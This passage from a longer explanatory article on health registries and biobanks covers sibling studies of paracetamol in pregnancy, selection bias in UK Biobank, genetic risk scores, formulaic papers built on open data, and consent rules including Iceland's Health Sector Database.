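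The researchers first compared children exposed to paracetamol in the womb with all unexposed children, adjusting for factors such as the mother's age, illnesses and other medicines. They estimated about one extra case of autism per 1,000 exposed children by the age of 10. They then compared siblings whose mother had taken paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share their parents, about half of their genetic variation and much of their home life, so this comparison removes many differences between families, including unmeasured ones.

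| Diagnosis | Hazard ratio, all children (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, siblings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.05 (1.02–1.08) | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| ADHD | 1.07 (1.05–1.10) | 0.98 (0.94–1.02) |
| Intellectual disability | 1.05 (1.00–1.10) | 1.01 (0.93–1.10) |

Sibling comparisons need enormous samples. *The challenges of selective fertility and carryover effects in within-sibship analyses* explains that, for a yes-or-no outcome, only families whose siblings differ in both exposure and diagnosis are informative. Researchers in Norway tried the method in 2021 on a cohort of 26,613 children. Among all children, at least 29 days of paracetamol use was associated with twice the rate of ADHD, but among siblings the hazard ratio was close to 1. Only 34 families were informative, and the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 2.05, so the drug might have halved the risk or doubled it.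 The Swedish comparison included more than 31,000 children from informative families.

The question became political on 22 September 2025, when President Donald Trump linked paracetamol use in pregnancy to rising autism diagnoses. The claim drew on a review of 46 studies by Prada and colleagues. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* (Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues, 2026) criticises that review in detail. Prada and colleagues counted how many studies found a statistically significant association, a method that gives a study of a few hundred children the same weight as one of 2.5 million.

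A Danish team led by Kira Philipsen Prahm began a new study after Trump's remarks and published it on 13 April 2026, less than seven months later. In that time, the team obtained permission, linked and analysed data on 1.5 million children, and completed peer review. A team new to Danish data might well take longer, but a country that had to recruit mothers and wait for their children to grow up would have needed a decade. This is strong evidence that registries speed up research, at least for questions about things they already record.

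The Danish result was also reassuring, though a little less precise than it may look. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* gives a hazard ratio for autism of 1.03 among all children, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.12, and the researchers concluded that an increase of more than 12% was unlikely. But among siblings, the ratio was 1.09 and the interval extended to 1.27. Only 2.1% of the children counted as exposed, because the team had data on prescriptions but not on over-the-counter purchases.

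### Do sibling comparisons hide a real effect?

Bauer and Swan (2024) criticize the Swedish study for the same weakness in *Response to Transmitter on Ahlqvist et al. APAP and neurodevelopment Cohort Study*. They argue that about half of pregnant women take paracetamol, in Sweden as elsewhere, so the 7.5% recorded as users must be a small fraction of those who took it. If so, Ahlqvist and colleagues would have counted many exposed children as unexposed, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

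A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 50 of every 100 mothers took the drug but the records identified only 7.5, then 42.5 of the remaining 92.5, or 46%, were users too. If the drug multiplied the risk of autism by R, the records would show a ratio of:

R / (0.54 + 0.46R)

A true increase of 20% would appear as about 10%. The dilution is worse among siblings, because a mother who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy is likely to take it in another. If 70% of the "unexposed" siblings had in fact been exposed, the 20% increase would appear as only 5%. The top of the Swedish interval for autism among siblings, 1.04, would then be compatible with a true increase of about 15%. But a drug that doubled the risk would still appear to raise it by about 18%, well outside the interval. Unrecorded use could therefore hide a small effect but not a large one. It is also less of a problem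 for heavy use, since midwives are probably more likely to record a drug that a woman takes regularly.

Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error*, tested the problem more generally. They simulated siblings in whom an exposure really did affect the outcome and no family factor confounded it, then added random errors to the exposure. For a continuous exposure, such as the number of days a woman took a drug, the share of the true effect that a sibling comparison recovers is approximately:

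(reliability − c) / (1 − c)

A small association that disappears among siblings, as in Sweden, does not prove that family factors caused it, because errors in the records can also make it disappear. If 70% of the variation in recorded exposure reflects real differences, and the correlation between siblings' recorded exposures is 0.4, an ordinary comparison recovers 70% of the effect but a sibling comparison recovers only half. In simulations of this case with 2,000 sibling pairs, about 90% of the samples gave statistically significant but false evidence of family confounding. If only 60% of the variation is real and the correlation is 0.6, all the recorded differences between siblings are errors, and the sibling comparison shows no effect.

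Bauer and Swan also argue that sibling comparisons may remove part of the drug's real effect. Paracetamol might harm the fetus through oxidative stress or hormonal changes, which tend to be similar within families. Tunnicliffe and colleagues accept that this is possible but point out that nobody has established such a pathway. The argument also holds only if the effect carries over between pregnancies. If paracetamol caused oxidative stress only in the pregnancy in which the mother took it, the exposed sibling would still be worse off, and the comparison would detect the difference.

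Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, has raised another objection, which Céline Gounder's *A New Tylenol Study Doesn’t Show What the Headlines May Claim* discusses. Siblings share a mother but not a pregnancy, so comparing them cannot remove the effect of a fever the mother had during only one pregnancy. This is true, but fever may harm the fetus and leads women to take paracetamol, so it should make the drug look more harmful and is a poor explanation for finding no association. Bhattacharya also notes that families in which only one pregnancy was exposed may be unusual, which limits how far the result applies to other families.

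The most puzzling evidence comes from a Taiwanese study of almost 2.1 million births. As in Sweden, a small association disappeared when researchers compared siblings. But epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that the results diverged when the researchers split the families by which child was exposed. The hazard ratios were 1.33 for ADHD and 1.75 for autism when it was the older child, but 0.75 and 0.74 when it was the younger.

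A drug could not plausibly harm first children and protect second ones. Oster, in *Why Tylenol Is (Still) Fine to Take During Pregnancy*, suggests that mothers whose first child had a diagnosis may have avoided the drug in their next pregnancy, but she stresses that this is speculation and that the Swedish data showed the opposite pattern. Older children may also have had more time to receive a diagnosis. If such a bias raised one ratio by the same factor as it lowered the other, taking the square root of their product would cancel it. This gives 1.00 for ADHD and 1.14 for autism (interval about 0.93 to 1.39). The Taiwanese data are therefore reassuring about ADHD but rather uninformative about autism. The researchers called their results inconclusive, according to Scimex's *Is there a link between paracetamol during pregnancy and autism and ADHD*.

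Studies elsewhere have mostly agreed with the Swedish one. EBSCO's *The Truth About Tylenol* describes a study in Japan that used insurance records on more than 180,000 births. A Hong Kong team used public hospital records to compare siblings and found no increase in autism or ADHD; the autism analysis included 124,333 children. Lee and Ahlqvist, who worked on the Swedish study, conclude in a commentary quoted in CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD* that the drug is unlikely to raise the risk of either. They seem right about any effect large enough to explain rising autism rates, but none of these studies can rule out an increase of a few percent.

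Countries outside the Nordic region can also do this kind of research. Teams in Asia repeated it within about two years using insurance claims and hospital records. Having the answer early also did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. The Swedish results had been public for more than a year when Trump spoke, yet Oster cites a study which found that paracetamol prescriptions in American emergency rooms fell by about 10% afterwards.

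### What registries leave out

Registries record what the health service did, but many causes of disease arise outside it. They usually leave out DNA, diet, alcohol and exercise, although birth registers do record whether pregnant women smoke. Many laboratory results are missing or cover only recent years. Someone who never sees a doctor about an illness will not be recorded as having it.

Blood samples measure paracetamol use more objectively than registries, which measure it poorly, but they cover only a brief period. The drug leaves the blood within about a day, so a sample of cord blood mostly shows what a woman took around the time of birth, perhaps for labour pain. A separate article with the same main title as Tunnicliffe's, *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, notes that studies which measured the drug in samples have tended to find stronger associations with autism and ADHD. But those studies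 include only a few hundred people, whereas a registry covers everyone, and they may have recruited unusual families.

The strongest example of what blood samples can add to medical records comes from the American armed forces. Researchers had long suspected that the Epstein–Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, contributes to multiple sclerosis (MS). In Danish records, people diagnosed with glandular fever were about twice as likely to develop MS later. But about 95% of adults carry the virus, and most never had symptoms that a doctor would record. To test the idea properly, researchers had to find people who were not yet infected and see what happened to them.

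The US military takes blood from its personnel when they join and about every two years afterwards, mainly to test for HIV, and keeps what is left. In 2022, Bjornevik and colleagues reported on 801 people with multiple sclerosis (MS) who had usable samples from before their illness, drawn from more than 10 million people who had served between 1993 and 2013. At the first sample, 35 had no sign of Epstein-Barr virus, and 34 of those became infected before MS began. Among similar people without MS who also started uninfected, only 57% became infected over the same period. Infection was associated with a 32-fold increase in the risk of MS.

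The interval around that figure is wide, from 4 to 245, because only one person developed MS without a detectable infection. Even the lower end is a large effect, though. Bjornevik and colleagues also found that another common virus, which spreads in a similar way, was not associated with a higher risk of MS. Levels of a protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells rose only after infection with Epstein–Barr, which makes it unlikely that early MS had made people more prone to infection.

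No Nordic registry could have produced this result, however far back its records go. The military collection's advantage was repeated samples from the same people over many years, which UK Biobank has for only some of its participants. Nobody had designed the collection to study MS, so it was not a national biobank in the usual sense.

Registries also record what happened without assigning anyone to a treatment, so hidden differences between groups can always remain. *Registry-based randomised clinical trials* describes how researchers can get around this by running a randomised trial inside a registry. In the TASTE trial, published in 2013, Nordic cardiologists randomly assigned 7,244 heart attack patients to have a clot sucked out of the artery or to have standard treatment alone. An existing heart registry supplied most of the data, and population records showed who had died. The extra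 procedure did not reduce deaths within 30 days. Because treatment was assigned at random, the researchers did not need to compare siblings or make elaborate adjustments.

### Records and organisation in the pandemic

Israel and Britain used central records to answer two urgent questions about COVID-19. Israel's largest health fund, Clalit, insures more than half the population and holds its members' test results, vaccinations, diagnoses and hospital stays. Vaccination began in December 2020, and by 24 February 2021 Clalit researchers had published a comparison of 596,618 vaccinated people with the same number of unvaccinated people, matched by age, sex, neighbourhood, health and other factors. From a week after the second dose, Pfizer's vaccine was 94% effective against symptomatic infection and 92% effective against severe disease.

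Pfizer's trial had already found 95% effectiveness against symptomatic infection. The Clalit study showed that the vaccine also worked in ordinary use, and it provided much better evidence about severe disease, of which the trial had recorded only ten cases. The researchers could also check how well they had matched the two groups, because the vaccine takes about 12 days to have any effect. During those days the groups had nearly identical infection rates, as they should have if they were comparable.

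Good records were necessary for this, but Denmark's are at least as complete. Israel's advantage was that it had vaccinated a far larger share of its people by January 2021. Its health funds gave the injections quickly, and its government had secured early supplies, partly by promising Pfizer data on the results. That agreement is a rare case of a country exchanging its records for a direct benefit to its patients.

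Britain's RECOVERY trial depended even more on organisation. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. Doctors in 176 hospitals randomly assigned patients to usual care or to one of several existing drugs. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. Among patients who needed no oxygen, the drug had no benefit and may have done harm.

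An observational study of medical records could easily have got this wrong, because doctors tend to give steroids to their sickest patients, which might have made the drug look dangerous. Hospital staff filled in one short form about each patient's outcome, and the team supplemented it with national data on deaths and hospital stays, so nobody had to arrange follow-up visits. This saved work when staff had very little time, and probably made it easier for so many hospitals to take part.

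However, most of the deaths in the dexamethasone trial happened in hospital within a few weeks, and hospitals could have reported them without a national database. The trial would have been much harder to run without a single health service, research nurses already working in its hospitals, fast ethical approval, and chief medical officers who urged doctors to enrol patients in a few national trials instead of many small ones. The Nordic countries had better-linked records but ran no trial of comparable size that spring, partly because they had fewer patients. For dexamethasone, at least, Britain's speed seems to have come mostly from how it organised its hospitals.

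## Who takes part and how accurate the records are

The Nordic registries include almost everyone, but a biobank includes only people who agree to join. UK Biobank's participants are healthier and better off than other Britons of the same age. This causes selection bias, the error that occurs when the people in a dataset differ from the population it is meant to describe. UK Biobank therefore gives poor estimates of how common diseases are in Britain, but the bias distorts most studies of their causes much less.

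### Who accepted UK Biobank's invitation

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.45% of them joined. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020) reports that the biobank's managers saved time and money by choosing not to contact undecided people again. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 8.3% of people in the least deprived areas joined, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. People aged 60 or over were three times as likely to join as people in their early forties.

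Fry and colleagues also compared participants with a national health survey. These figures are for people aged 45 to 54:

| | Men, UK Biobank | Men, England | Women, UK Biobank | Women, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current smokers | 15% | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Obese | 25.6% | 31.5% | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Diabetes | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Any cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% | 2.4% | 10.3% |

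The last row may exaggerate the difference, because much of it comes from heart murmurs and irregular heartbeats, which people may report differently depending on how a survey asks. For heart attacks and angina alone, the figures for men were 2.8% and 3.6%. Death rates, which are harder to dispute, were 46% lower among male participants aged 70 to 74 than among men of that age in general, and 56% lower for women. Prostate cancer was more common among participants, perhaps because health-conscious men are more likely to get tested for it.

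### How selection bias shrinks a sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much such bias matters when researchers use a sample to estimate an average, such as the share of people with diabetes. The error is exactly:

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which measures how much people vary. The correlation between the trait and taking part is ρ, which would be close to zero if researchers picked people at random. A random sample of m people has a typical error of about σ/√m. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size, the largest random sample that the biased one can match:

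[f/(1 − f)] / ρ²

For UK Biobank, f is about 0.055. If ρ were 0.005, its 500,000 participants would give an effective sample size of about 2,300. Meng found a correlation of about that size in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. Even a correlation this small would mean that answers from 2.3 million voters predicted Trump's share of the vote no better than a random sample of about 400.

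Recruiting more volunteers does little to solve this. If Our Future Health reached its target of five million people, about 9% of British adults, it would match a random sample of about 4,000, assuming the same ρ of 0.005. Halving ρ would quadruple the effective sample size without adding participants.

For health itself, the correlation is much larger than 0.005. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) found that 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census. By Meng's formula, ρ is about −0.04 and the effective sample size is about 35. Ignoring the bias would give a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points for an estimate that is wrong by nearly 5 points.

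Meng's formula applies to averages, and a sample that is useless for estimating them may still be good for other purposes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of large COVID-19 surveys, points out that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. If the same kinds of people respond every month, much of the bias cancels when researchers compare one month with the next. Supporters of UK Biobank make a similar argument about comparing participants with one another.

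### When comparisons between participants hold up

Fry and colleagues argue that researchers can measure how a risk factor affects disease without a representative sample. Batty and colleagues tested this by comparing UK Biobank with 18 British studies in which an average of 68% of the people invited had taken part. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who never had, compared with 1.99 times in the other studies. Most other risk factors gave similar results, although the link between smoking and lung cancer was weaker in UK Biobank.

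Associations can survive because biases sometimes cancel. Suppose researchers compare how often older and younger people are ill. The odds ratio among participants equals the true odds ratio multiplied by:

(a × d) / (b × c)

Here a and b are the shares of ill and healthy older people who join, and c and d are the corresponding shares of younger people. If illness halves the chance of joining at every age, the factor is 1 and the odds ratio is correct, even though the sample includes too few ill people. But if illness halves the chance for younger people and quarters it for older people, the factor is 0.5. A true odds ratio of 1.6 would then appear as 0.8, and older people would seem healthier than younger ones.

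Van Alten and colleagues found something similar in UK Biobank. Participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely to report poor health than younger participants, whereas in the census people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely to report it. All 21 associations they tested differed from those in the census. These tests were unusually hard because most involved characteristics such as education, employment and home ownership, which strongly affect who volunteers. But the bias also affected a medically important result. Participants who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of the most active ones, and this figure rose to 2.03 after the researchers corrected for who had joined.

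### What reweighting changes

To make this correction, van Alten and colleagues used the census to estimate how likely each participant had been to join. They weighted each person by one divided by that probability, so someone from a group in which 2% joined would count four times as much as someone from a group in which 8% did. The weighting removed 87% of the bias in the associations on average, but it made the estimates considerably less precise, leaving the 491,000 participants about as informative as a representative sample of 157,000.

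After weighting, 8.5% of participants were in poor health, still below the census figure of 9.3%. By Meng's formula, weighting raised the effective sample size for this average from 35 to roughly 1,300, a large improvement but still no larger than the sample in an ordinary opinion poll. Weighting also can't correct for traits that the census doesn't record, such as personality.

*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) used similar weights in GWASs of 19 traits. Among 1,690 significant variants, the estimated effect shrank by at least a fifth for 25% and grew by at least a fifth for 17%. It found no evidence that any effect changed direction. Results for education, diet, smoking and body mass index changed most, while those for cholesterol and blood pressure changed little. This is fairly reassuring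 for companies looking for drug targets, which mainly need to know which gene matters and the direction of its effect.

A later study with better weights found more bias. In *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025) compared weighted and unweighted results for ten traits. The genetic correlation between the two sets of results would be 1 if they reflected the same genetic influences. It was 0.99 for height and body mass index, but 0.80 for breast cancer and 0.66 for type 1 diabetes, so selection bias can affect diseases as well as social traits.

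Weighting reduces statistical power too much to use in every genetic search. In the 2025 study, it cut the effective sample size by 62% on average, and the number of significant variants for body mass index fell from 1,205 to 127. Most of the variants that lost significance probably reflect real associations, because the weighted and unweighted results agreed closely. A sensible approach is to search the full sample without weights, then use weights to check whether important findings hold up.

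Genes also influence who joins. Outside the sex chromosomes, men and women should carry each variant equally often, but in UK Biobank and 23andMe some variants are more common in one sex, probably because they affect men's and women's willingness to take part differently. Van Alten and colleagues note that collections that enrol people more passively don't show this pattern. Song, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2025), in *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation*, found that recorded traits don't fully account for the genetic influence on joining, so weights based on those traits miss some of the bias. But their own correction made little difference to most estimates. For example, the share of variation in education that they attributed to genes rose from 21% to 22%.

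The bias is more serious for conditions that keep people from volunteering. UK Biobank participants with schizophrenia have milder symptoms and lower genetic risk than patients in general, according to a review by Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues (2026), *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*. The review also describes a GWAS of a reasoning test that participants took some years after joining. After researchers corrected for missing participants, only 3 of the 11 associated genomic regions remained significant.

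Countries with good registries can correct for selection more directly because they have records on the people who didn't join. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases* (Rayner, Hannigan and colleagues, 2026) used Norwegian registers on about 297,000 mothers, 29% of whom had joined a birth cohort. Weights based on these records removed 93% of the bias in averages and 75% of the bias in associations. Weights that corrected only for later dropout removed 22% and 14%. Many cohorts can calculate only dropout weights because they have no data on the people who never joined.

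Hospital biobanks have other biases. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* found that participants in a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, differed from other patients in their social circumstances and use of health care. Reweighting helped the researchers reproduce more genetic associations already known from other studies, even though it reduced the effective sample size.

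### How well genetic risk scores transfer between populations

Even a representative British biobank would include few people from most of the world's populations. UK Biobank's participants were 94.6% white, almost the same share as among people of their age in the 2001 census. Fry and colleagues counted 8,066 Black, 1,837 Pakistani and 236 Bangladeshi participants.

These small numbers limit who can benefit from polygenic risk scores, which Estonia is testing as a guide to prescribing statins. In 2022 Privé and colleagues built scores for 245 traits from the data of UK Biobank participants with British ancestry, then tested them on participants with other ancestries. They measured accuracy as the share of a trait's variation that a score explained:

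| Ancestry | Average accuracy relative to British participants |
|---|---|
| Polish | 94% |
| Indian | 65% |
| Chinese | 49% |
| Caribbean | 25% |
| Nigerian | 18% |

All these people lived in Britain and had the same tests, so differences between health systems can't explain the gap. As in the height study, most of it seems to come from differences in the frequency of genetic variants and in which variants people inherit together. Wang and colleagues estimated in 2020 that these differences explain 70–80% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index.

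Accuracy also declines gradually with genetic distance, without sharp boundaries between ethnic groups. Ding and colleagues found in 2023 that, across 84 traits, the correlation between a score's accuracy and a person's genetic distance from the people used to build it was −0.95. Even among people of the same ancestry, a score can be more accurate for one sex, age group or income level than another. A score built from healthy volunteers may therefore be less accurate for the patients a doctor sees.

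Other collections provide some of the data that UK Biobank lacks. In 2024 the All of Us programme in the United States described 245,388 whole genomes, 77% of them from people in groups that medical research has tended to neglect. The genomes contained more than 275 million previously unreported variants. Taiwan's Precision Medicine Initiative has enrolled more than half a million people, mostly of Han Chinese ancestry, and in 2025 its researchers published risk scores designed for that population.

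Chinese data have also helped to test whether moderate drinking protects against stroke, which European data could not easily settle. People who drink moderately often have fewer strokes than people who don't drink, but this may be because some people give up alcohol when they become ill. Many East Asians carry a variant of the gene *ALDH2* that makes drinking unpleasant and is almost absent in Europeans. In 2019 Millwood and colleagues used this variant and another to compare men in the China Kadoorie Biobank whose genes inclined them to drink different amounts. The apparent benefit of moderate drinking disappeared, and the risk of stroke rose steadily with the amount of alcohol. The variants were not linked to stroke among women, very few of whom drank, which suggests that alcohol was responsible for the higher risk among men.

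A country whose population is missing from the large biobanks has a good reason to collect its own data, because its patients would otherwise get less accurate predictions. Collecting it would help the country catch up with those that already have suitable scores, but wouldn't put it ahead of them.

### Errors and gaps in medical records

Biobanks usually learn about illness from codes that hospitals and doctors enter for administrative reasons. In 2019 Wilkinson and colleagues checked the full medical records of 120 UK Biobank participants whose codes indicated dementia, and found that about 83% had it. The codes were less reliable about the type of dementia. They were correct for 71% of people recorded with Alzheimer's disease and only 44% of those recorded with vascular dementia, which results from poor blood supply to the brain.

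False cases weaken a genetic study. If a share q of the recorded cases are real and the rest are genetically similar to healthy people, the estimated effect of a variant shrinks to about q times its true size, and the strength of the signal shrinks to about q² times what it would be. When 71% of recorded cases are real, a study needs about twice as many cases to find the same variant, and when 44% are real, it needs about five times as many. Errors may also lead a study to link genes to the wrong disease. Many people wrongly recorded as having vascular dementia probably have Alzheimer's, so a study of vascular dementia could find genes for Alzheimer's instead.

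Missing diagnoses reduce the number of cases a study can analyse. Suppose 10% of participants have had depression but hospital records show only half of these cases. The other half would be counted as healthy, but they would make up only about 5% of the comparison group, so the estimated effects would shrink by about 5%. Losing half the cases would do the study more harm. The recorded cases are also likely to be the most severe, since most people with depression never go to hospital for it.

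Before the government approved wider access in 2026, UK Biobank had GP records for fewer than half of its participants. The new records will add many cases, but they will also add errors. Rayner and colleagues described the diagnoses of anxiety, depression and ADHD in their Norwegian data as only "probable", because the codes came from many kinds of visit and not necessarily from a formal assessment.

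A biobank's size in petabytes is no guide to these problems, and much of the data is repetition. Sequencing machines typically read each part of a genome about 30 times to catch errors, so the raw data for one person can take up tens of gigabytes. A list of the four or five million places where that person differs from the standard reference genome takes up far less.

### Mass-produced papers from open data

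The number of papers from a dataset is also becoming a worse measure of its value. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) counted papers that named any of 36 health datasets in the title or abstract. It identified nine datasets, including UK Biobank and FinnGen, with rapid growth in the number of papers and signs that papers were formulaic. Papers using these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than expected from earlier trends. The number rose 2.3-fold for UK Biobank and 5.5-fold for FinnGen, compared with 1.4-fold for genomics as a whole.

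Spick and colleagues suspect that much of this growth comes from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale, with help from generative AI. Titles became more alike, and the share of FinnGen titles containing the word "causal" rose from 17% to 31%. Growth was fastest in China, where FinnGen papers rose from 76 to 569. However, the researchers didn't review the papers individually, and they acknowledge that some growth may be legitimate. For example, the word "plasma" became much more common in UK Biobank titles, as one would expect after the release of data on proteins in participants' blood.

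The problem is better documented for NHANES, an American health survey whose data anyone can download. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) describe papers that link a single factor to a single disease without correcting for the number of combinations that could have been tested. Geneticists make this correction in genome-wide association studies. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 had appeared in 2024 by early October, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026) in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*.

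Formulaic papers based on FinnGen and UK Biobank often use Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants as natural experiments. The Chinese alcohol study used the same method. Done carefully, it can provide good evidence about causes, but anyone can run a basic version with published summary statistics from two GWASs, one for the possible cause and one for the disease. Selection bias in the original data can also bias the results. Schoeler and colleagues found that the estimated effect of coffee drinking on body mass index fell by about a fifth after weighting.

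Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have responded by refusing to consider studies based only on NHANES unless the authors add other research. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) suggests ways for editors, reviewers and readers to recognise formulaic papers. China's supreme court has told lower courts to crack down on paper mills. UK Biobank gives each approved project a number, which a journal can use to check that the authors had permission to use the biobank's individual records.

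Spick and colleagues want more data holders to approve projects individually and require researchers to register their analyses in advance. That could work for datasets like NHANES, but it would do little about papers based on summary statistics that are already public. Withdrawing those statistics would hinder researchers who pool them to find disease genes. Spick and colleagues also suggest journals could treat simple associations in open data as already known and decline to publish them. This would remove the incentive to mass-produce such papers while leaving the data open.

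## How consent rules shape what can be collected

Every biobank and registry needs legal permission to use people's samples or records, and countries differ widely in how they get it. Some ask each person to sign a form, some include everyone who doesn't object, and the Nordic registries don't ask at all. These rules affect how many people are included, what researchers may do with the data, and, in some cases, whether a project survives. In 1998, for example, Iceland's parliament approved a database of the whole country's medical records without asking patients, but nobody ever built it.

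### From signed consent to no consent

| Collection | What people agree to | Coverage | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Broad consent | 5.45% of the people invited | Health research by approved academic and company researchers |
| Estonian Biobank | Broad consent under a dedicated law | About a fifth of adults | Research, public health and participants' own care |
| Finnish hospital biobanks | Broad consent under a biobank law, with an opt-out for some older samples | Close to 10% of the population in FinnGen | Research in the fields each biobank has declared |
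| Danish and Swedish registries | Nothing; authorities approve each project | Nearly everyone | Approved research and official statistics |
| Iceland's Health Sector Database | Nothing, but people could opt out | Planned for everyone, living and dead; never built | Health research and planning by one licensed company |

Broad consent is a single agreement that covers future health research not yet specified. UK Biobank's volunteers could not have known in 2007 that laboratories would measure thousands of proteins in their blood, but their agreement covered it. They can withdraw at any time, as some did after someone offered participants' data for sale in April 2026. People who give broad consent have to trust the biobank to choose and police the projects. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, cite the April incident to argue that biobanks should keep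 checking how approved researchers use data.

Consent doesn't guarantee access. UK Biobank's participants agreed when they joined to let researchers see their GP records, but the government approved wider access only in 2026, 16 years after recruitment ended.

Estonia's parliament passed the Human Genes Research Act in 2000, before the biobank had recruited anyone. The law requires each participant's written consent and forbids the police and courts from using the biobank as evidence. It also lets participants choose not to know their genetic results. Even with written consent required, recruitment was fast once the government paid for it. A campaign that began in 2018 added 100,000 people in about a year.

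Finland's Biobank Act, in force since 2013, lets hospitals ask patients for broad consent during ordinary care. It also lets biobanks add samples collected before the Act without new consent, if an ethics committee approves and people have a chance to object. FinnGen could therefore use decades of older samples as well as those from new patients.

### Iceland's Health Sector Database

In late 1997 Kári Stefánsson, deCODE's founder, proposed to the health minister a database of all Icelanders' medical records. deCODE would link it to family trees and genetic data, although people would still have to consent to giving DNA. Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*, reports that Stefánsson drafted the first bill. That bill had no opt-out, but Parliament added one before passing the Health Sector Database Act on 17 December 1998. In January 2000 the government gave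 deCODE an exclusive 12-year licence.

People who sent in a form by 17 June 1999 could keep all their records out of Iceland's database. Anyone who objected later could only stop new records from being added, until deCODE agreed in 2001 to delete old ones on request. Lewis's *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object* reports that about 9,000 of 270,000 residents had opted out by the deadline and that polls showed 88% support. Opt-outs eventually reached about 20,000, or 7% of the population.

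Doctors were a bigger obstacle than the public. deCODE needed a contract with every hospital and practice, and several physicians said they would refuse to hand over their patients' records. Critics also doubted that the data would be anonymous. Software would turn each identity number into a code that could not be reversed directly, but anyone able to run the software could feed in the national register of 275,000 people and match every name to its code.

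Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir was born in 1985, and her father died in 1991. In February 2000 her guardian asked the Medical Director of Health to keep her father's records out of the database. The Medical Director refused because the Act did not let relatives opt out on behalf of the dead. A district court ruled against her, but the Supreme Court upheld her claim on 27 November 2003.

In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court agreed that Ragnhildur could not exercise her father's rights, because these had ended with his death. However, her own privacy was at stake, because his records might reveal hereditary traits that she shared. The court then considered whether the Act protected her privacy. It accepted that the encryption was practically unbreakable, but the licence seemed to require only that deCODE encrypt the identity number and leave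 out names and exact addresses. Someone's age, town, job, education and diagnosis might still identify them. The Act also set no clear limits on the queries users could run. Public committees would supervise the database, but the court ruled that supervision could not replace clear rules in the law.

The court did not strike down the whole Act, and it stated that passing on records without explicit consent was not necessarily unconstitutional. Gertz regrets that the judges wrote so little about consent, and worries that their reasoning about shared traits could let people object to the use of a grandparent's records or those of a living parent. The worry about grandparents is reasonable, but living parents can decide for themselves, and this case concerned a parent who had died.

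The judgment probably ended a project that was already failing. Almost four years after deCODE got its licence, nobody had started compiling the database, and the judges noted doubts that anyone would. deCODE had moved on to research with people who agreed to take part, and the discoveries that made it famous began with these volunteers. According to a company paper quoted by openDemocracy, about 80,000 people had volunteered, including more than 90% of Icelanders over 65.

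### Inferring the genomes of people who never agreed

deCODE did not study only those people, however. Its Alzheimer's research had also used estimated genotypes for relatives who never gave a sample, and the company then asked to link such estimates for 280,000 Icelanders to hospital records. Kaiser (2013), in *Pioneering Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan*, reports that the country's data protection authority refused. The authority ruled on 28 May 2013 that deCODE must first seek these people's consent, although the company had already published six papers using the method, according to Yandell, in *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent*.

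The ruling did not remove the problem. According to Techdirt's *Should People Be Told Key Results Of Genetic Tests They Never Took?*, Stefánsson later said that deCODE could produce a report on genetic disease for every person in Iceland. Some Icelanders carry a *BRCA2* gene variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, and a warning could save their lives. But they had never asked for a test, and some might prefer not to know. In 2018 deCODE opened a website where people could request their result.

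Individual consent cannot fully settle such cases, because a parent and child share half their DNA. The Supreme Court had relied on this fact when it let a daughter object to the use of her father's records. Once more than half of a country's adults have joined a collection, nearly everyone has a close relative in it.

### How projects in England and Sweden lost permission

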